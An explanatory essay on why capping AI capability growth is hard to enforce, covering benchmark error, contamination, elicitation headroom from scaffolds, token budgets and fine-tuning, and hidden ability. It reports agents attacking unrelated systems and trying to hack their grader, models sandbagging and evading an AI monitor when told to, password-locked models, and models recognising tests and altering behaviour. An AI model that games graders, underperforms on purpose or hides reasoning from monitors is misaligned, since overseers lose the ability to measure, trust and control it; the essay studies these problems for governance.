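Even a precise score can be a poor measure of what a model can do, partly because developers tune models to particular benchmarks to raise their scores. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. If so, those models are further behind the leading closed models than their scores suggest. In October, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity.

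Contamination has a similar effect without anyone intending it. Test questions and answers circulate online and end up in training text, so a model may remember an answer that it couldn't work out. If a model can solve half of a test and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the other half, it scores 60% instead of 50%.

A model can also cheat during the test. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hack their grader, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Suppose that an agent honestly solves 60 of 100 tasks and fools the grader on another 15. Cheating raises its score from 60% to 75%, which on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 adds 3.5 index points, or three months of growth at the current rate. Testers would have to read the records of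 each attempt to know which score to use.

Sometimes the test itself is flawed. Epoch verified only one of the eight benchmarks in its latest batch of reviews. It rated three as flawed and did not have enough information to judge the other four.

Perhaps the largest gap is between tasks a computer can mark and work that needs judgement. Models improve fast where success is easy to check. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The same autumn, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet replace its staff. Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six, including the two at the top of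 Epoch's own index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Other users are more impressed. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks and called it a fully capable AI engineer. Both findings can be true, because engineers can run a program to see whether it works, while an editor has to read an article to judge it. This difference matters for a cap because high scores on tests that a computer can mark may exaggerate what a model can do in an office. A model could also later become much better at open-ended research while its scores barely moved.

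All of this evidence comes from a market in which companies want high scores, but under a cap they would want low ones. A company could stop preparing its models for the benchmarks that counted toward the cap and put the effort into skills that no benchmark covered. Its official growth would slow, even if its models were improving as fast as before. It could also leave better prompts and tools out of the official test, or have a model underperform on purpose.

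### Would private tests help?

AI Futures Project suggests guiding its proposed compute shares with an index like Epoch's, but with some private benchmarks to make it harder to game. Outside testers would have access to companies' internal models, and the index might focus on dangerous abilities such as automating AI research.

Private questions would largely prevent contamination and make it harder to train for a particular test. A company that knew only that the government tested for software skills would have to improve, or neglect, software skills in general. Private tests would still saturate, so someone would have to write a harder one every year or so. The questions would also have to stay secret even though the testers run them on the company's own models.

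Results from private tests are also hard for outsiders to compare with other results. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's values are not comparable with Epoch's because few tests link the internal data to the public data. A government index would need enough shared tests to link it to the public scale, and companies could prepare for those tests.

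Under the group's plan, the government would use the index only to check whether growth has dropped from 14 points a year to about 5, and could change the computing limits again six months later. An error of two points matters less for that purpose than for deciding whether a company has broken the law, where it would be a serious problem.

### Holding a model back at a threshold

A capability threshold removes the need to measure growth. A company whose model reaches a set level of ability must stop until its safeguards are good enough. Amodei favours this approach. In June, he wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, and compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments this power over models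 that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with protections against its misuse.

Amodei's later essays extend the idea from releases to training and internal use. He argues that the risk depends on how developers build a model as well as on how capable it is. For example, whether criminals can use a model for a cyberattack depends on its safeguards, and the risk of losing control of it depends on how carefully the company trained it and whether the company is willing to hold it back. If that is right, a fixed speed limit would delay careful and careless companies equally, while a threshold would reward a company for doing the safety work sooner.

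Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. First, AI has advanced drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because it helps to build its successors. Second, the swarm that attacked Hugging Face did little damage only because it was not more capable. In September, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thinks one or two extra years before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the danger, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, behave in ways researchers can learn from. Outside evaluators would confirm that companies had used the time well.

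A threshold still needs a measurement and a margin for error. Suppose a regulator checks models every three months and wants none to pass a certain index value without safeguards. At the current pace, the frontier rises by 3.5 points between checks, and the measurement could be about 1.5 points too low. The rule would have to take effect about five points below that value, or roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Such margins are hard to justify, as Anthropic found before it dropped its sixfold margin.

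Somebody also has to decide how much danger is too much. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). AI safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Even with a threshold for how bad the harm must be, assessors would still have to judge how likely it was.

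### Limiting the risk itself

The risk ceiling from AI Futures Project would use estimates of the chance that a company's activities over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. Several independent assessors would work inside each company with the same access as an employee, and each would make an estimate. The government would then take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company.

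The group's example limit of 1% a month comes from the same worked example as the 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario. It assumes three leading companies and a dangerous period of 18 months at full speed. The group supposes that a risk ceiling could reduce the 75% to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

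$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 18} \approx 42\%$$

The total risk depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. If it lasted three years and companies reached the monthly ceiling every month, the total risk would rise to 66%. A monthly ceiling therefore limits the total risk only if the period is short or if companies stay well below the ceiling for most of it.

A 1% risk per month is very high by the standards of other industries. The group notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread evenly, 1% a month is about 14,000 times that per hour, and the failure here is humanity's permanent disempowerment or extinction. Even so, the group expects that companies might find the limit extremely hard to meet.

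Companies could meet a risk ceiling in ways other than slowing down. A company could choose a training method that was ten times less efficient but safer, or withdraw a model that it caught trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. It could also move ahead when it had strong evidence of safety, and then use the more capable models for safety research. None of this would count towards meeting a limit on computing or scores. AI Futures Project therefore prefers a well-run risk ceiling to its other options. But it expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe, and worries that a focus on the coming months would give companies little reason to invest in long-term safety research.

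By the end of November, people at the group were arguing against relying on such judgements for now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) considers a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control, and must halt development if it cannot. Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and would probably end up approving dangerous development.

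Better risk assessment would not answer all of Westover's objections. Even if auditors could tell exactly which models were too dangerous to deploy, spies could steal the algorithms behind a model its developer withheld. A company that promises to stop later is also less believable than one that slows down today, and a halt without warning may leave governments too little time to negotiate. Companies might also avoid tests in which a model could misbehave, since a bad result could stop their work.

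People disagree less about the goal than about the timing. Westover thinks a competent organisation would ideally decide at every moment how much and what type of AI research was worth doing, partly by assessing the risks. But countries could not agree on such a system or write it into law, and the science it needs doesn't exist yet. In the meantime, Westover would restrict research computing or keep recent models out of AI research, because neither rule requires anyone to prove that a model is safe.

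Someone still has to use judgement to decide how strict those rules should be and when to relax them. Lifland (2026) accepts this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, preferring caps on research computing to capability thresholds but still supporting giving the government the power to block a model. Officials would make contested decisions with immature methods, but the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

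## How much can a finished model still improve?

Suppose a cap takes effect and every company freezes the weights of its best model. The model's test scores could still rise, because people could write better prompts for it, connect it to better tools, let it think for longer, or run it a hundred times on the same problem and keep the best answer. Elicitation headroom is the gap between a model's measured capability and what methods like these could get from it.

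A cap on training compute would restrict very few of these improvements, because most of them require no training. A cap on test scores would cover them only if the testers also used the new methods. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives such improvements as a reason to test more often, since advances in reasoning let the company improve its models "sometimes without major new training runs".

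### A common unit for different techniques

These techniques help with different tasks, so their benefits are hard to compare. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted these benefits into compute-equivalent gains, the measure that Gundlach and colleagues applied to training methods. A technique has a gain of 5 if a model without it would need five times the training compute to reach the same score.

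For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on questions about facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those questions was more than 20. Many of the survey's figures are lower bounds like this one, because Davidson and colleagues used only published results.

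| Technique | How it works | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | The prompt includes a few solved examples | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5–50× |
| Chain of thought | The prompt asks the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | 10× |
| Toolformer | The model calls a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics | 1× |
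| LATS agent | The model searches for a solution and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | 80× |
| Verification | A second model rates 100 candidate solutions and submits the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200× |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5. Those that needed extra training typically used less than 1% of the original training run's compute.

A compute-equivalent gain can also be converted into time. Suppose somebody writes a new scaffold for a frozen model. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work in steps. If the scaffold has a gain of 5, and software efficiency in training normally triples each year, better training methods would take

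$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 3} \approx 1.5 \text{ years}$$

to bring the same improvement. The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Growth in software efficiency per year | Time that a fivefold gain is worth |
|---|---|
| 2× | 2.3 years |
| 3× | 1.5 years |
| 10× | 8 months |
| 50× | 5 months |

This conversion assumes that the scaffold helps with every task as much as it helps on the test, which is rarely true. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tests, and none on many others. At threefold a year, the gain at following instructions would be worth seven and a half years of progress.

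The conversion also assumes that the gain is the same for models of any size, although chain-of-thought prompting typically helps larger models more. It leaves out the higher cost of running the model. And it counts some progress twice if the growth rate already includes better scaffolds, or if the testers already used a similar scaffold to measure the original score.

Developers have since trained their models to reason step by step, so asking a 2026 model to do so should improve its performance much less than it did in 2023. Estimating how much current models can still improve therefore requires newer tests.

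### Scaffolds and teams of agents

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested, for two models, whether the coding products that AI companies sell get more out of a model than a general-purpose scaffold does. METR normally uses one of two scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, before each step, one copy of the model gives advice, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

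Neither product did significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. METR resampled the results many times to check whether the differences could be due to chance. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The products may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for work that a person checks along the way. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended its run by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply.

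Scaffolds made a much larger difference in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026). GAIA consists of general office-style tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds: ReAct, one that writes a full plan before acting, and one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher on the harder tasks with its best scaffold than with its worst. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points.

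The 28-point figure leaves out attempts affected by a software fault, and the difference falls to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, so the planning scaffolds may have partly replaced thinking that the models would normally do. The ReAct version had a different web tool from the other two, which could also explain some of the difference.

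The strongest Anthropic model gained the most on the harder tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The team scaffold beat ReAct on those tasks for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. So a regulator can't assume that headroom will shrink as models improve, or that a scaffold that helps one company's model will help another's.

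Starace cites an even wider gap from earlier work. In a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the problems in a coding benchmark with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. In another study, Ndzomga found that changing the scaffold makes scores hard to predict but leaves the ranking of models fairly stable. A stable ranking is enough for customers choosing between models, but a cap on test scores depends on the scores themselves.

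### Longer thinking

Letting a model use more tokens on a task is the simplest way to improve its performance. Researchers call the resulting improvement inference scaling. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has studied it in the most detail.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with up to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model was running out of room for new text, it summarised its earlier work and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gain from raising the token budget from the usual level to the largest tested.

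| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

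The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual token budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on them rose by about 25% as the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual budget, which was small. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little when feedback is weak.

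Where scores level off also depends on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early, while newer ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the largest budget. AISI tested ten models on a set of hacking puzzles with up to 50 million tokens, and all ten were still improving at that limit. A budget that was large enough last year may therefore be too small for newer models.

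AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also tests seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on longer attacks, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the person running the model. Results for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, did level off on the same network, but only after it had completed most of the attack.

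A larger token budget matters most for long tasks. According to AISI, an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A small budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and lowers the measured time horizon. On the hacking puzzles, one recent model's time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about four hours with 50 million.

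The larger token budget increased the model's time horizon sixfold, or by 2.6 doublings, without any change to its weights. Under a rule that allowed one doubling a year, that increase alone would equal more than two and a half years of permitted growth. For the best models, AISI estimates that the horizon rises from 2 hours to 14, but the higher figure is an extrapolation because its longest puzzle takes a person 12 hours. Capability also seems to grow faster when models are tested with a larger budget. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

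When METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed. This is compatible with AISI's result, because METR started from a larger budget and used different tasks. AISI's agents also got feedback on whether they had solved a puzzle, so they could keep trying if they hadn't.

Some of the apparent benefit of larger budgets comes from giving a model enough time to finish a long job. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* separates this from spending more on the same task. A person also costs twice as much for a job that takes twice as long. The post predicts a similar pattern for AI models up to a certain task length, after which each further increase takes more and more computing. The distinction matters little for a cap on measured capability, because the score of an unchanged model rises in both cases.

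Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published results for models of different sizes to see how far longer thinking can replace training. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,000. The models with less training therefore needed about 14 times as many tokens. The article gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but its two token counts give the lower figure.

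Ruiloba Portilla also found that in every period, scores eventually level off as models spend more tokens, and that models with more training compute score higher at any token budget. This is fairly good news for a cap on training compute, since longer thinking can't raise a small model's ability indefinitely. But the number of tokens a model can usefully spend has generally grown over time. The comparison also mixes models from different developers, so differences in training data and methods may explain part of the result.

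### Many attempts

If a model solves a problem in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. But somebody has to recognise the right answer, which is hard when a computer can't check it. Another option is to take the most common answer, but this fails if the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right.

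Repeated attempts work well on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, because agents can usually see their score as they work. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR researcher joelbkr recalls that scores kept rising in an almost straight line as the team collected more data, although the team had expected them to level off quickly with more attempts.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, gives a less favourable result. Combining three runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra by majority vote changed the average score by only 0.5 points, and combining them by consensus lowered it slightly. Using an answer key to choose the best of the three added 4.5 points, so the runs contained better answers, but the model had no reliable way to select them. Asking for more reasoning effort didn't help, although it used only 12%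 more tokens.

AISI's results also depend on feedback. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, further submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Even the 9.3 points overstate the improvement, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submission was right. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

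Repeated attempts can therefore yield new gains long after a model's release. If somebody builds a better checker a year into a cap, people can use it to pick out right answers that the frozen model was already producing some of the time.

### Light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a strict freeze would forbid it, but a limit on large training runs would not. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, training on a carefully cleaned set of scientific texts took about 10% of the original compute and had a gain of about 5 on science tests and more than 67 on mathematics tests. Teaching Toolformer to use tools took about 0.1% of the original compute. For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 0.1% is 10²³ FLOP, which is the limit on further training in MIRI's draft treaty.

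Fine-tuning can also make the benefits of longer thinking permanent. A company can let a model think at length, keep the best answers and train the model on them, so that it later reaches similar answers with fewer tokens. Ruiloba Portilla considers this a greater threat to training limits than longer thinking alone. The evidence that companies do this on a large scale is circumstantial, but such training data has become cheaper to produce because running models now costs much less.

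AI agents can do some of the fine-tuning. In the PostTrainBench benchmark, an agent has ten hours on one H100 chip to improve a model that has had only its basic training. According to joelbkr, several agents usually stopped after two to four hours, even though longer runs tended to give better results. The agents' scores therefore probably understate how well they can improve other models.

Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after pretraining increase effective compute threefold each year. At that rate, two years without any new pretraining would bring a ninefold gain. However, the estimate comes from a period when companies regularly released larger models, and the gains might run out sooner if the underlying model stayed the same.

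### Could a rule limit the headroom?

Headroom is hard to limit because people can measure it only by improving the model. If a better scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 60%, the testers learn that the headroom was at least 20 points, but not how much is left. If using more tokens stops helping, another method might still work. McFadyen and colleagues note that their own results could have been higher with other tools or scaffolds.

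A law could instead limit the methods of elicitation, for example by capping the number of tokens per task. Users could get around that by splitting tasks. A ban on better scaffolds would be even harder to enforce, because anyone with access to a model can write one. As Davidson and colleagues note, few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but many can afford to improve an existing one. A cap on research compute would restrict some of this work inside AI companies.

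Allowing for headroom in advance is more practical. Suppose a government doesn't want any model to exceed an eight-hour time horizon, and experience suggests that better elicitation can increase a measured horizon sixfold after release. The government would have to stop companies at a measured horizon of 80 minutes. If the testers had already used a very large token budget, the measured horizon would already include much of that increase, and the government could set a smaller margin. Careful testing therefore benefits companies too, because it lets them build models closer to the limit.

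### Stated effort, margins and repeated tests

To make scores comparable, a law would have to state how much effort testers must make. joelbkr suggests letting the model spend tokens until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until the tokens cost more than paying a person to do the same task. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would show whether a larger budget would still let a model complete harder tasks. Both proposals cover computing but not the human work of writing prompts and scaffolds. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on the scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper and less on the rest.

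Thorough tests are also expensive. Mantell and Stewart report that many software benchmarks allow about $1 to $10 of computing per task. MirrorCode, in which an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, allows far more, and one run took 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's MirrorCode leaderboard uses 30 tasks with three runs each. Even if every run cost $2,600, testing one model would cost about $234,000, which a leading AI company or a government could afford but most academic groups could not.

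A safety margin has to cover whatever the tests missed. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it asked whether the model would still be safe if time horizons grew rapidly for another six months. If they doubled every four months, they would grow by a factor of 2.8, less than half the sixfold increase that AISI got from a larger token budget on its hacking puzzles. The two figures concern different tasks, but they suggest that a margin based on the usual pace of progress can be too small if the original test used a low token budget. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's statements about how well it had elicited the model's abilities.

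OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It requires "appropriate safety margins" but gives no number, and says that the company has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI did this with Astra before the model's release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the company still decides how much evidence is enough.

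Anthropic relies more on repeated assessment. Its regular risk reports cover all of its publicly available models, including those that haven't changed since the previous report. If it concludes that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The reports must include test results and other evidence about each model's abilities, but the rules don't specify how much elicitation the tests must include.

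The longer the interval between tests, the more a model's capability can rise unnoticed as people develop new scaffolds and prompts. Short intervals can lead to rushed tests, which is partly why Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six in 2024. In that year's review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers, but it judged it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

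## Can a model's true ability be hidden from a test?

A test can understate a model's ability without anyone intending it. The testers may use a poor scaffold or too few tokens, or the model may refuse to answer. Researchers call this under-elicitation. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. A developer can sandbag by making its model do badly on official tests, and a model might also sandbag without its developer's knowledge.

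A cap on measured capability would reward companies for low scores. AI Futures Project expects that companies might make their models underperform on tests of AI research, so they could progress faster without triggering stricter limits on computing. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of deception to the way Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions.

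### Scores that refusals pull down

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that understated a model's ability without any deception. Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But it had refused to answer 16 of the questions, and counting every refusal as correct raises its score to 90%. OpenAI reports both figures and treats the higher one as a cautious upper bound.

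Outside testers had a similar problem with Claude Fable 5. When its safeguards flagged a prompt, most testers got a refusal, which they could mark as a failure or replace with an answer from another model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some testers tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others scored the product as customers would experience it.

Under a cap, a company could openly lower its model's score by adding a safeguard that makes the model refuse AI research tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 already mentions safeguards for "frontier LLM development". A law would therefore have to either give testers access to the model without its safeguards or count refusals as successes.

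### How much ability does fine-tuning bring back?

Researchers have studied hidden ability by training models to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. The password restores full performance, so the researchers know how much ability there is to recover.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and multiple-choice exam questions. They tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the models without using the password. On tasks that required long answers, a single correct example was often enough to recover most of it. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a full solution. Examples from one subject usually restored ability in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

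Adding more examples didn't make up for poor ones. A model fine-tuned on examples from a weaker model did better than the weaker model but often stayed well below its own full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognise correct answers but no examples. In one method, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds and was trained on the best 64 from each. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining faults. It worked less well in mathematics, because the model rarely found a correct answer without the password and so there was little to reward.

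In a toy experiment, fine-tuning eventually recovered the hidden ability of very small models. Models that had underperformed since the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples as models that had learned to underperform later.

### Finding the models that underperform

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test that AISI ran that year. One team prepared five models. Two of them, called Cedar and Oak, underperformed on purpose, and the other three were harmless. A second team had to work out which were which.

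The second team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and judged only Cedar fit to deploy. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but wrongly stopped suspecting Oak. It now had two of the five right, fewer than the three it would have got by calling every model harmless.

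The team's mistakes show that ordinary weakness can easily look deliberate. Two of the harmless models had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which misled both people and software. An AI reviewer also found one of these two suspicious because its score, 49.9%, was so close to half. The third was an ordinary small model that the first team had padded to look larger, so the testers expected it to perform better and became suspicious when it didn't.

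Fine-tuning was much better at recovering hidden ability than at identifying the models that had it. Training on one correct example from a test restored full performance on that test in both Cedar and Oak. The team missed Oak because it ran out of time to try this on hacking puzzles, the only task on which Oak underperformed. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so fine-tuning had added ability beyond what was hidden.

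Fine-tuning also improved some models whose ability was not hidden. One of these models gained ten points on graduate-level science questions, from a starting score of about 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, that gain equals two index points. If officials fine-tuned this year's model but not last year's, an honest company could lose 40% of a five-point yearly allowance because of the change in method.

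Fine-tuning could fail when the examples came from the wrong task. Oak's score on the hacking puzzles did not move after training on general reasoning or programming. But a single science example raised the hacking score of Cedar, which underperformed more broadly, by 17 points. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not help with either, though Taylor and colleagues note that it had worked in earlier studies. One of these, by Hofstätter and colleagues in 2025, also found that fine-tuning on a few examples was effective.

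AISI's results come from ten models over two games, too few to estimate how often an audit would succeed. Cedar and Oak were versions of the same Llama model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without being trained to.

### Underperformance without special training

Models can also underperform when told to, without special training. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by van der Weij and colleagues as evidence that models can adjust their performance to resemble a weaker system. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. With a slope of 0.2, that drop corresponds to 4.6 index points, or about four months of growth at the current pace.

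OpenAI then checked whether another AI model, acting as a monitor, could tell from Astra's written reasoning that it was underperforming. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had spoiled, compared with nearly all of those spoiled by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not hide its reasoning when OpenAI merely mentioned the monitor. But the first layer of the company's regular monitoring caught almost no underperformance on this test, whatever the instructions. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

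In other experiments, researchers give the model a reason to score low but don't tell it to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI deception, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo also found that the goals in the prompt strongly influenced how deceptive the model was, so these results don't show how often models would sandbag without such prompts.

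Evidence of unprompted sandbagging is much weaker. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no unprompted sabotage of safety research in four models, and AISI found none in Astra either. Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is nevertheless "very worried" that Astra sandbags on safety tasks it doesn't like. This is his suspicion, and OpenAI has not reported it as a finding.

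### Models that recognise a test

To sandbag only on official tests, a model has to recognise them. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of this on about 26% of the problems in a widely used programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Newer models show more signs of recognising tests than their predecessors. Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 come from cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI's system card.

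| Test | What the testers counted | Newer model | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding tasks | Reasoning that mentions a test | 9.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | Reasoning that mentions a test | 41.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Anthropic's automated behaviour audit | Internal signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice | 43% (Claude Mythos 5.2) | 35% (Claude Mythos 5.1) |

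The rows are not comparable with one another. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that counts based on written reasoning are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made it misbehave more in some cases.

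Other results suggest the opposite. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the size and even the direction of the effect differ between models. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often awareness shaped Mythos 5.2's choices but not whether those choices got better or worse.

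Most of this research concerns models' behaviour rather than their ability, and it doesn't show that models answer fewer questions correctly when they notice a test. Still, some evaluators already doubt their own results. Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because the model often recognised the tests. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment for the same reason.

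A regulator enforcing a cap would have a similar problem with low scores. Barring cheating or memorised answers, a model can't score well on a hard test without the ability being tested, but it can score badly for many reasons. A high score could therefore prove that a company had broken the cap, but a low score couldn't prove that it had complied.

### Would auditors catch it?

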